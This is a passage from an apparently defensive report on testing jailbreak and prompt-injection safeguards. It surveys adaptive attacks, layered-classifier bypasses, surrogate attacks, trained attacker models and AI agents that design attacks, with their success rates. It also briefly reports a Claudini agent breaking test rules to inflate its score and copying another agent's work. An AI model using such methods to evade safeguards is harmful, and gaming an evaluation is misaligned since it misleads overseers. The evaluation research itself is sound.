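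Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants did not know whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions. They beat all 40 challenges, even though most individual entries failed. Against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of entries succeeded. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the entrants together succeeded in all of them and the program in 69%, but this compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

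The study is strong evidence against relying on fixed attacks to test defences, but its success rates don't apply directly to a hosted chatbot. Only two of the 12 defences were tested against jailbreaks. Some attacks used confidence scores or word probabilities that a hosted service may not reveal, and no attacker was banned. The benchmarks differed between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

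They also left out "plan-then-execute" defences, such as CaMeL, in which the assistant decides what to do before it reads any untrusted text. Planted instructions can't change a plan already made, so most of the chosen attacks would have failed automatically. But such an assistant can handle fewer kinds of task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar defences against an attacker who knows their rules.

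Later studies found the same pattern, though the defences did not always collapse. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard that had cut a fixed attack's success rate to nearly zero still failed in about one episode in three against an attacker that adapted. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents that use add-on instructions called skills. Its main results came from attacks built before the guard was final, so a further test ran the attacker again against the finished guard. In that test, attacks on privacy and data flow succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% without a guard. Attacks on the integrity of a skill's specification succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% without a guard. These results suggest that some protection can survive adaptation, though the amount may differ a lot by type of attack. The attacker had only three rounds of refinement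 and might do better with more.

### What to freeze

A defence is frozen when every part of it is fixed and recorded before the attackers begin. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, then list the safeguards planned for the deployed system, and only then gather evidence. For a hosted model, the list must include much more than the model's name, because changing a classifier threshold can affect the result as much as changing the model.

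Each entry below should include the date it took effect, the date its test ended and the name of the person who confirmed it.

| Item | What to record | A change that would spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact dated identifier, numerical precision and reasoning budget | A general name starts pointing to a newer model |
| System prompt | Full text, plus the tools and documents the model can use | Someone adds a warning about the testers' topic |
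| Classifiers | Version of every input, output and internal monitor, and the policy each enforces | Engineers retrain one on the testers' prompts |
| Thresholds | The score at which each classifier blocks, flags or asks for a second check | The provider tightens them for the test and loosens them at launch |
| Routing | Which model answers which requests, for each type of account and for the app and the API | Blocked requests begin to go to a weaker model |
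| Sampling | Randomness settings, maximum length and number of answers per request | The provider lowers the randomness, so repeated attempts give fewer different answers |
| Ban rules | What triggers a warning, review or ban, how quickly, and whether testers are exempt | Staff recognise the testers and ban them by hand |
| Judge | The people, model or rubric that scores answers, with its version | A stricter judge scores the second half |
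| Success criterion | How specific and useful an answer must be, and how many requests an attack must unblock | The provider raises the bar after seeing a success |

Ban rules are easy to forget because providers often exempt test accounts so that testing can continue. This is reasonable, but the results then cover the model and its classifiers without the account system. A report should credit bans as part of the defence only if they were enforced during the test.

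A provider can freeze a defence without revealing it. The provider can compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and give the hashes to the testers at the start. If there is a dispute later, the provider can show the file to an auditor, who checks it against the hash. The provider can also test the same frozen defence against informed and uninformed teams.

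Such records would also make results from different companies easier to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. Two attack success rates are hard to compare if one company tested with strict thresholds and exempt accounts, and the other with its ordinary settings. Reporting what was not properly tested also helps. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives results only for attackers who know the defence they face, and identifies the one defence for which its budget did not allow an adaptive attack.

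### Tuning the defence on the test attacks

A developer who adjusts a defence until it withstands a set of attacks is moving second. The result belongs on the left side of the inequality, where the defender has the advantage, but readers will probably take it as a forecast of the result when real attackers move second. In the two-by-two example, a developer who knows only about Attack 1 will choose Defence A and report 0%.

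This resembles testing a model on its own training examples, a familiar mistake in machine learning. The usual remedy of holding some examples back helps, but it isn't enough here, because held-back attacks normally come from the same sources as the rest, and a real attacker can look elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues draw a comparison with image classifiers, where training on a stock of ready-made attacks gave protection that soon failed. Meaningful robustness came only when training kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and that robustness extended only to the kinds of attack used in training.

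Evidence from safety classifiers is suggestive but harder to interpret. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guard models. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets, but only 33.8% of the new prompts written for the study. Young suspects that some of the public prompts had been in the training data. However, the new set had only 145 prompts, and many disguised a harmful request in the language of business or research, which may have made them harder to classify. The accuracy of one of IBM's guard models fell by only 6.5 percentage points, which suggests that a large drop is not inevitable.

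Defences that update themselves can hide the same problem. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a system that writes new detection rules when it encounters a new prompt injection. An attacker who could read the rules, and who had up to five tries with one-bit feedback, produced 38 inputs that got past them. After one update the system caught all 38, while false alarms on harmless inputs rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. This is evidence that the system can respond quickly, but the check used the same 38 inputs that had prompted the update, so it doesn't show how many tries the attacker would need to get past the new rules.

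*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) has a similar gap. Its defence began with no rules and received attacks in batches of 20. After the first batch, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero, because one rule could cover a family of similar prompts. The attacks came from four fixed methods, none of which adapted to the new rules. The result is therefore much more encouraging for defending against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet than against those who write them.

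### When a live service changes without notice

A live service can change during a test and spoil the results, even when nobody means to cheat. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports repeated tests of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the scores Grok gave on its website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75 and averaged 71, although xAI had documented no change of version. The average through the API was 24.8 both times. These were not jailbreak tests, but a jailbreak tester who did half the work before such a change and half after it would report an average that didn't describe the service at either time.

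Outsiders have little way to rule this out. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the company's safety report. Only two published a list showing which dated version each general model name currently pointed to. DeepSeek's general name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases over 19 months. None of the seven companies that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot used.

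Abraham and Bucknall used only public documents and ordinary API access, so they may have missed much better records that companies keep internally. The hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a hash and keeps old versions available, so exact identification is feasible, at least for models whose files the host holds. Results can also depend on the host. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so test results for an OpenAI model on one may not hold on the other.

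Testers can at least look for changes themselves. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of drift, which is the share of a fixed set of requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

D = probability that g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)

Here x is a request drawn from the set, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the kinds of outcome it gets from the two versions, such as an answer or a refusal. In a jailbreak test, the team could send the same 300 requests at the start and end of each week. Because models answer with some randomness, D will rarely be exactly zero. If two runs an hour apart differ on 6 requests (2%) and a run a week later differs on 30 (10%), something has probably changed. Comparing results request by request is better than comparing averages. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes research showing that an update can improve a model's average performance while making it worse at particular tasks.

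*RADE* acknowledges that this check misses some changes. It can't detect a change in an answer's content if the outcome is still "answered". It also misses a patch that blocks only the testers' newest jailbreak, which is the change most likely to make the provider's defence look better than it is. A dated statement from the provider that nothing on the checklist changed is therefore better evidence than any outside measurement, provided somebody can audit it. If something on the checklist does change, the team should record the date and report the results from before and after the change as two separate tests.

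### Testing a provider that patches

Testing a frozen service could make the provider look weaker than it is, because real providers watch for jailbreaks and fix them, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. This objection is fair, and a mathematical argument supports it.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) considers a provider that keeps finding and repairing attacks. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each unrepaired one has at least probability ε of being found in any round. Suppose every repair works and no later update undoes it. Then the probability that any attack still works after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, the provider can be 95% sure of having repaired them all after 991 rounds.

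Fixing the defence goes much faster when each repair stops many related attacks. Suppose each round turns up one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If each repair stops only the attack found, the provider needs about 7,500 rounds on average to stop them all. If the attacks fall into 20 families of 50 and each repair stops a whole family, the provider needs about 72 rounds on average. A provider that blocks the exact wording of each reported prompt is therefore much worse off than one that fixes the underlying weakness.

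The assumptions are demanding, though, because further training can weaken earlier safeguards, and some attacks may be so unusual that the provider's tests never find them. The list of attacks may also be infinite, since longer conversations and new tools allow attacks that weren't possible before. An attacker needs only one working attack, and Majumdar and Chavan show that with an infinite list, at least one can still work at every moment even if the provider eventually fixes each one.

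Experience with software suggests that a patch that stops the original attack may not stop the next one. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set an AI attacker against an AI defender that repaired vulnerable code. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker then read the patch and found another way in. Customers of a hosted model, unlike this attacker, can't read its patches. The rounds also came from continuing sessions, so they aren't 117 independent trials. The result shows that rerunning the original attack proves little about a patch, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often jailbreak patches fail.

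Fast repair can still discourage attackers, even if the provider never finds every weakness. In a second model, Majumdar and Chavan have the provider commit to a level of effort, which the attacker observes before deciding whether to search at all. The attacker gives up if

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where m is the rate at which the provider finds the weakness first, μ is the rate at which it repairs one that someone is already exploiting, v is what a working attack earns per day, r is how fast one unit of effort finds an attack, and c is what that unit costs. Suppose an attack earns $1,000 a day, and a $500 unit of effort finds one at a rate of 0.1 per day. The right side is then 0.2. A provider that takes five days on average to find a weakness (m = 0.2) and one day to repair it (μ = 1) just deters this attacker. So does one that takes ten days to find it and half a day to repair it. These figures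 are invented, and a real provider would struggle to estimate them. The model also assumes that an attack earns money for as long as it works, which doesn't fit someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

A test can give the provider credit for patching if the provider freezes its update rule before the attackers start. The rule should specify who may change what, what evidence they may use, how quickly they must act, and how many extra false alarms they may cause. The rule also needs some protection against false reports. *CAITLYN* notes that an attacker could submit fabricated samples to make the defence block harmless requests or let real attacks through. In the notation used earlier, d now stands for the whole rule, and the attacker still moves second.

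The test then runs in rounds:

1. The provider freezes the first version of the service, the update rule and the number of rounds, and dates all three.
2. The attackers work until they have spent the agreed query budget, and the testers record what succeeded.
3. The provider receives only the evidence that its rule allows and patches the service within its time limit.
4. The provider freezes the new version. The testers rerun the old attacks and a set of harmless requests.
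5. The attackers begin a fresh attack on the new version with a new query budget.

The fresh attack in step 5 gives the main result. The old attacks in step 4 only show whether the patch did what its makers intended and whether earlier repairs still work. The number of rounds should be fixed in advance, because a provider that can stop at any time will be tempted to stop after a good round. The report should also include the time between each successful attack and its repair, since the attack works on real customers' accounts throughout that period.

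In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a small automated version of such a test, with AI models on both teams. The red team tried to get answers to harmful requests from a standard benchmark, with up to 30 attempts per request. The blue team studied the successful jailbreaks and wrote new rules for a guard that screened the prompts. The red team then attacked the updated guard. Over four rounds, the share of requests on which the red team failed rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of attempts needed for each success rose from 1.50 to 11.09. Later guards also did better against attacks from earlier rounds and wrongly blocked very few harmless prompts.

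Huang and colleagues also tested the first and last guards on fixed prompts from outside benchmarks. On one of these, JailbreakBench, the first guard stopped 96% of attacks and the last stopped 99%. Yet the first guard had failed on every request against a red team that could keep trying. Four rounds of repair lowered the red team's success rate from 100%, but it still succeeded on 55% of requests.

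The check on harmless requests is necessary because a defender can always stop an attack by breaking the service, as a jailbreak guard would if it refused every biology question. In a separate experiment on ten software vulnerabilities, Huang and colleagues compared their method with a group of AI agents that repaired code without an opposing attacker. In up to 60% of cases, the group's repairs stopped the attack only by disabling the software. This never happened when the defender received precise reports from an attacker.

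These figures probably don't transfer to a commercial service. Huang and colleagues put a small model with weak safety training behind the guard so that the effects of changing the guard would be easier to see. A better-trained model would refuse some of what the guard let through. On the other hand, the red team was the same few AI models throughout, and they started each round with no memory of the previous one. Human attackers would have used what they learned about the guard in the first round to attack it in the second.

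## Choosing the attackers for a test

Huang and colleagues' guard might have done worse against a stronger red team. A defence's strength depends on how well it withstands the best possible attack, but a test tries only a few attacks, so its result is a minimum for what attackers could achieve.

Adding an attacker can't lower that minimum, and raises it most when the new attacker succeeds where the others failed. In the 2024 study *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues ran six automated attacks on a model protected by a defence called DERTA. The best attack succeeded on 35% of harmful requests, but for 68% of the requests, at least one attack succeeded. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore choose attackers that work in different ways and rely on different information.

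### Automated attackers and the information they use

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of automated attacker, with 512 attempts for each of 40 harmful requests. The table gives some of the attackers' success rates. Best-of-N and PAIR are older attacks, and the group developed Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) itself. The "best earlier attack" is whichever older attack did best on that target. The detector is a safety classifier that screens both requests and answers.

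| Target | Best-of-N | PAIR | Best earlier attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 40% | 72% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 12% | 12% | 25% | 72% |
| The same, plus a detector | 7% | 0% | 20% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B with adversarial training | 0% | 17% | 45% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 85% | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B plus a detector | 12% | 23% | 55% | 65% |

The cheapest attacker to simulate is one who reuses published jailbreaks. This attacker needs little skill and no information about the target, and pays only for the requests. The test misses jailbreaks written after the list was compiled and those designed for the particular defence being tested. It still belongs in every test, because any novice can copy a published jailbreak that works.

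*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more prompt injections left AI agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of injections may be the same attack repeated. An evaluator should count distinct techniques as well as successful prompts.

Best-of-N sends many randomly altered versions of one request and keeps any that works. The attacker needs only a way to recognise a harmful answer. Each attempt is cheap, but an attack may take hundreds of similar attempts, so a provider that looks for repetition has a good chance of noticing. Best-of-N did as well as any earlier attack in the table against plain Llama 3, but it never succeeded against the adversarially trained version because it doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. Evaluators should include it to find out whether persistence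 alone is enough to jailbreak a model.

PAIR and the related attack TAP use a second AI model, which reads each reply and revises the prompt. They need informative replies, so one-bit feedback helps them little. They can use few requests; the 2023 paper on PAIR is titled *Jailbreaking black box large language models in twenty queries*. The main extra cost is running the second model. These attacks tend to miss any approach that the second model doesn't generate, and they did poorly once a detector was placed in front of the target.

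The success of this kind of attack depends heavily on the attacker model, so old results may understate what it can do now. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues in which four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, planned and held whole conversations with their targets. Their overall success rate was 97.14%.

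Any test of a chat service should include attacks that use a whole conversation, because a series of harmless-looking messages can lead to a harmful answer. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) split five such attacks into components to see which ones mattered. The way an attack wrote its prompts explained most of the differences in success. Complex methods for inventing new strategies were often unnecessary, because repeated sampling from one fixed strategy could do about as well. Combining the best parts of two attacks produced one that beat both originals on 19 of 21 target models. An evaluator who runs only the published versions may therefore miss a stronger attack that is fairly easy to assemble from them.

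An attacker can also prepare the attack on a surrogate model, which takes mainly computing time and hides most of the work from the provider. A guest on CyberScoop's podcast described jailbreaks from small open-weight models that worked straight away on leading commercial systems (*Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*). Limbach and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between models of similar robustness but much less well when one was far better defended than the other. A surrogate attack is most worth including when the provider relies on spotting repeated probing.

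### Trained attackers

IHO is a trained attacker model. During training, it writes prompts, the target answers them, and a judge model scores how harmful the answers are. The attacker then becomes more likely to write prompts like those whose answers scored as more harmful. IHO needs only the target's text, so it can be used on a hosted model. It can be trained once and then reused for many requests and targets.

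Limbach and colleagues also tested IHO on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind an API with an undisclosed content classifier. With 128 attempts per request, IHO succeeded on 85% of requests, compared with 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1, an earlier trained attacker. A version of IHO trained only on Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5%, perhaps because it had more successes to learn from against a weaker target.

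These percentages come from an automated judge, and a trained attacker can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Checks against human labels found that such judges could overstate success rates by as much as 213%. IHO kept a clear lead after a correction for this, although only one person did the labelling. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that can take a new goal in ordinary language, but the paper also relies on automated judging, and the attacker was trained in English. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most testing is limited to English, so even a small test should include some requests in another language that the service's customers use.

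Limbach and colleagues had planned to test OpenAI's models too, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, despite their research grant for red-teaming. For similar reasons, they didn't test Anthropic's models either. The suspension is a mildly good sign about OpenAI's account monitoring. It also means outsiders have tested some of the best-guarded services less thoroughly with this kind of attack, so the lack of a published success against them is weak evidence that they are secure. Any large evaluation should include a trained attacker, used with the provider's written permission. A small evaluation can use a ready-made attacker, such as the one Limbach and colleagues have released.

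### Why layers need a test of the whole service

Suppose a service has three layers of defence, and each one, tested alone, lets through 10% of the same set of attacks. Multiplying these rates gives a rate of 0.1% for all three layers together, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. The true rate could be anywhere from zero, if no attack gets past all three, to 10%, if the same attacks get past each one. The separate tests can't distinguish between these cases, and an attacker who designs prompts with all three layers in mind may succeed more than 10% of the time.

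Running an ordinary attack on the complete service can also be misleading. If the attack was developed to overcome a model's training, the first classifier may block it every time. The attack success rate would then be 0%, but only because nobody had tried to get past the classifier.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, showed how large this error can be. They built a research pipeline in which one classifier checked the request, the open-weight model Qwen3-14B answered it, and another classifier checked the answer. They made the classifiers strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which few real services would accept. An earlier black-box attack, PAP, succeeded on 0% of a set of unambiguously harmful requests, while STACK, which they designed for layered defences, succeeded on 71%.

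The attacker in that test could see which layer had blocked each request. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a version of the attack for an attacker who couldn't see which layer had blocked a request. They prepared it on a surrogate pipeline, and it succeeded on 33%. Preparing the first version took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which would cost about $1,500 at an assumed $3 an hour. The second took 15 hours, or about $45.

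The layers did give some protection, since PAP succeeded more often against the bare model than STACK did against the full pipeline. The 71% is also the result for the best of four finished versions of the attack. Both classifiers were fairly small models, and the second checked each answer only once it was complete. A service that checks text as the model writes it would be harder to attack this way, and McKenzie and colleagues expect their surrogate version to fail against one. But in 2025 they found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking the components separately, so the general problem isn't confined to research pipelines.

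They recommend that providers make every refusal look the same, whichever layer caused it, though honest developers would then lose the labels that help them fix false alarms. Testers should get layer-by-layer results, as OpenAI's outside testers do, even if customers don't, but the main result should come from testing the complete service. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) goes further and argues that red teams should start from the product's safety requirements and include its monitoring.

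### People against machines

Until recently, most of the evidence suggested that skilled people found jailbreaks that automated attacks missed. The best-known study, by Li and colleagues, used experienced attackers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. They worked on 240 harmful requests through a chat window. Up to three people attempted each request, and they had 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and an AI model then checked the apparent successes.

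| Defence | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5% | 8% | 52% |
| LAT | 6% | 10% | 75% |
| DERTA | 35% | 68% | 88% |

Ranking defences by their results against the automated attacks could also put them in the wrong order. Automated attacks had a 0% success rate against a fourth defence, Cygnet, in its developers' own tests, so it looked stronger than RR. But human attackers beat Cygnet on 70% of requests and RR on 52%.

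But the contest was uneven because people could hold a conversation, whereas every automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92% of the human successes took more than one message, so some of the gap came from the number of messages rather than human ingenuity. Li and colleagues warn against reading the study as proof that people are better attackers. Using people also took far more labour. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, but testing one defence could use up to 360 hours of attackers' time if every request went to three people for the full half hour.

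Attackers without the relevant expertise can also miss a lot. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, a team of attackers tried to recover biological knowledge that developers had attempted to remove from a model. None of the attackers had technical experience in biosecurity, and they struggled to finish within 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the time limit. After 240 hours in total, the attackers had succeeded on 51% of the questions, twice the rate of the six automated attacks combined.

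A fixed time limit can also make one part of a service look much safer than it is. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a model that took experts about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. If the experts had been limited to half an hour per request, they might have reported that the biology safeguards were unbreakable.

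Prizes are another way to pay for human effort. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge and $8,000 to the overall winner. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries to break a scenario. The automated search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and the researchers noticed no strategy in its output that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet. They think several independent runs would have helped it, because its results varied a lot between runs. Prizes have since grown. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the contest offers $300,000 in prize money to people who jailbreak leading companies' models.

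Some evidence, however, favours automated attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed attempts at a set of AI hacking challenges and found that users who automated at least part of their attack succeeded 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Users who relied on automation alone did best, at 76.9%. But only 3–5% of users automated anything, and people who can write such software are probably better attackers anyway, so the users' skill may explain the difference as much as their tools do.

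It is no longer safe to assume that a human red team will find whatever automated attacks miss, or that a service is secure because people failed to break it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that its automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, beat a defence against which human testers had only one full success in 3,700 hours. In October 2026, an automated system at Anthropic outperformed human participants in 23 of 24 safety tests and found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*.

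Human testers are still worth paying for. Counting wins doesn't show whether the losing attacker found something the winner missed, and the DERTA example shows that such finds are the reason to use a second attacker. A biologist can tell whether an answer would actually help someone, and an experienced attacker may try routes that nobody thought to give the software, such as a forgotten older model on the same account.

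### AI agents that design attacks

PAIR uses an AI model to write prompts. A newer approach has an AI agent invent and improve the attack program itself. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents such as Claude Code a library of more than 30 published attacks, a script that scored new ones and a fixed amount of computing per attempt. The agents then wrote, tested and revised attack programs, mostly without human help.

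One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best published attack got past it on 47.5% of 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two separate runs by the agent produced attacks with quite different designs, which succeeded on 75% and 80% of those requests. In a prompt-injection test on the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the best agent-designed attacks succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best published attack after automatic tuning. The agents had developed those attacks only on unrelated models.

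The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. The researchers repeated one experiment with a single published attack instead of the full library, although the agents could still search the internet. On a score where lower is better, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the library and 2.12 without it, while GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with it and 6.03 without it. Most improvements came from combining and tuning existing methods, and new ideas were rare. Defenders may still have reason to worry, because the library is public and recombining its methods was enough to beat every attack in it.

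All of these attacks need white-box access to the target, so an outsider can't run them directly on a hosted model. But a provider can run them on its own classifiers, and there are black-box versions of the same idea. The agent in *AutoRISE* (2026) rewrites attack strategies using only API calls, keeps notes on how the target behaves and gets detailed feedback from three judge models. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a tool in which an agent chooses and runs existing attacks for the operator, which is less ambitious but easier to add to a routine test.

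An evaluator has to supervise these agents. Late in one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to break the rules of the test, for example by exceeding the permitted attack length. Its score improved dramatically, but the gain didn't carry over to new requests. The evaluator should therefore keep some requests hidden from the agent and base the reported result on those. In another run, an agent noticed a competing agent on the same computers and started copying its solutions, so the researchers stopped it and went back to an earlier point.

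### One standard suite or a new attack for each defence?

Research on image classifiers had a similar problem with weak tests, and a standard set of attacks did much to solve it. AutoAttack, published in 2020, combines several different attacks that need no tuning. Anyone with a new defence can run it and compare the result with other people's. It also prevents developers from accidentally or deliberately testing a defence with a weak attack of their own.

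Limbach and colleagues want an equivalent for jailbreaks and offer IHO as a step towards one. They argue that attacks made by hand for each defence take too much expert time to repeat and are hard to compare. They include Nasr and colleagues' attacks among these and add that those attacks need immense computing power. IHO runs unchanged on a model alone or on one surrounded by classifiers.

Nasr and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that attacking language models is more like ordinary computer security, where experts write specialised attacks for each system, than like research on images. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* supports this view with evidence from older models. Its attacks reached a 100% success rate on every model tested, according to an AI judge, but only because the researchers adapted them. Different models were vulnerable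 to different prompts, and some had weaknesses caused by features of their APIs.

As Rando and colleagues pointed out, the image researchers' problem was also much more clearly defined, so one suite of attacks could cover most of it. A jailbreaker has more options, such as spreading a request over several messages or using a feature the provider has just added. And once a jailbreak suite is public, developers can train against it, which would turn it into another list of known attacks.

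The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because IHO works best when it trains against the particular target. Limbach and colleagues propose standardising mainly the procedure for producing attacks, rather than the attacks themselves. *Claudini* similarly proposes that a defence should count as robust only if it survives an AI agent that is free to develop attacks against it. Its results also suggest that a test suite should include some tuning, since published attacks can be much weaker on their default settings than when tuned.

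Testers can also standardise the conditions while letting attackers choose their own prompts for each model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and ranked them by the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak. This makes the models easier to compare without assuming that the same prompt should work on all of them.

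A standard suite of attacks is therefore useful as a minimum requirement. Failing it is enough to show that a service is insecure, but a service that passes still needs a harder test by attackers who know how the service works and have time to design attacks for it.

### A minimum set of attackers

The table below assumes that a small evaluation has two people, two weeks and ordinary customer access, and that a large one has a team, several months and the provider's cooperation. The amounts are suggestions. If the small evaluation runs short of time, it should prioritise the known prompts, an attacker model that holds whole conversations, and one skilled person who has read everything public about the defence. Together they cover the weaknesses that novices can exploit by copying prompts, the ones that cheap automation can find, and some that are specific to the service.

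| Attacker | Small evaluation | Large evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed known prompts | A few dozen distinct techniques, some in a second language | A larger set in several languages, rerun after every update |
| Random variation (Best-of-N) | A sample of the harmful requests | All the harmful requests |
| A model that revises after each reply | One current model, with whole conversations | Several different models, with and without details of the defence |
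| Attacks prepared on a surrogate | Ready-made attacks only | New attacks, prepared on a copy or imitation of the whole pipeline |
| Trained attacker model | A ready-made one, if the provider permits it | One trained against the service itself |
| Skilled people | One experienced attacker for at least a week | A team that includes subject specialists and knows the defence in detail, plus a contest with prizes |
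| AI agent that designs attacks | Optional, through the API | Required, with supervision and hidden requests; white-box access to the classifiers where possible |
| Attack designed for all the layers together | The skilled person's main task | A separate team that can see which layer blocked each request |

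## Counting attempts and judging success

Readers can compare attackers' success rates only if they know how many tries each attacker had. A 60% success rate within five tries is much worse for a provider than 60% within a hundred, but a report could list both as "60%".

### Success at a stated budget

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, measure an attacker's budget in target calls. A target call is one answer from the model under attack. Five answers to a single API request count as five calls, and refusals, blocked responses and warm-up attempts count too. The success rate at a budget of B calls is then

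ASR@B = requests that the attack breaks within B calls ÷ all requests

He and colleagues also report the average number of target calls (ATC). The attack stops at its first success on each request, and a request it never breaks counts as B calls. Suppose an attacker has ten calls for each of four requests, breaks the first three on calls 1, 4 and 9, and never breaks the fourth. ASR@1 is 25%, ASR@5 is 50% and ASR@10 is 75%. The ATC is (1 + 4 + 9 + 10) ÷ 4 = 6. The fourth request counts as 10 only because the test stopped there, so an ATC also means little without its budget.

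He and colleagues ran 11 existing attacks with up to 100 calls per request. On the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which uses a second model to revise its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which tries random variations. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. TAP still had the lower ATC at 100 calls, 16.2 against 27.4, because it broke most requests early. An attacker who fears a ban would probably prefer TAP, and one with plenty of accounts might prefer Best-of-N.

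The table gives average success rates across five target models on a different set of 100 requests. PAIR ranked last of eight attacks with one call, third with five and sixth with 100 calls.

| Calls per request | Best-of-N | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 16.4% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 27.2% | 36.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 38.4% | 45.2% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 78.6% | 71.6% | 54.4% |

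These figures aren't a general ranking of the attacks, because TAP and PAIR relied on a small attacker model and might do better with a stronger one, and the test didn't cover attacks that use a whole conversation. He and colleagues also repeatedly resampled the requests to see how much the results depended on them. The overall shape of the curves was stable, but some attacks were too close to separate at a given budget.

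Target calls are a sensible main unit because every black-box attack needs them and the provider can count them, but they leave out work done elsewhere. To break 60% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, the ReNeLLM attack needed only one target call per request but about 17 calls to its own attacker model. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and about 7 attacker calls. The count also excludes the length of each prompt and the time people spent writing it. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates, broke 90.7% of requests on average with at most eight calls each, but only because people had already designed the templates.

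### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If every try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, a single try almost always fails. But a thousand tries have a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 3,000 tries have a 95% chance. A provider could therefore truthfully report a 0.1% success rate for single tries even if a patient attacker would break the service in an afternoon.

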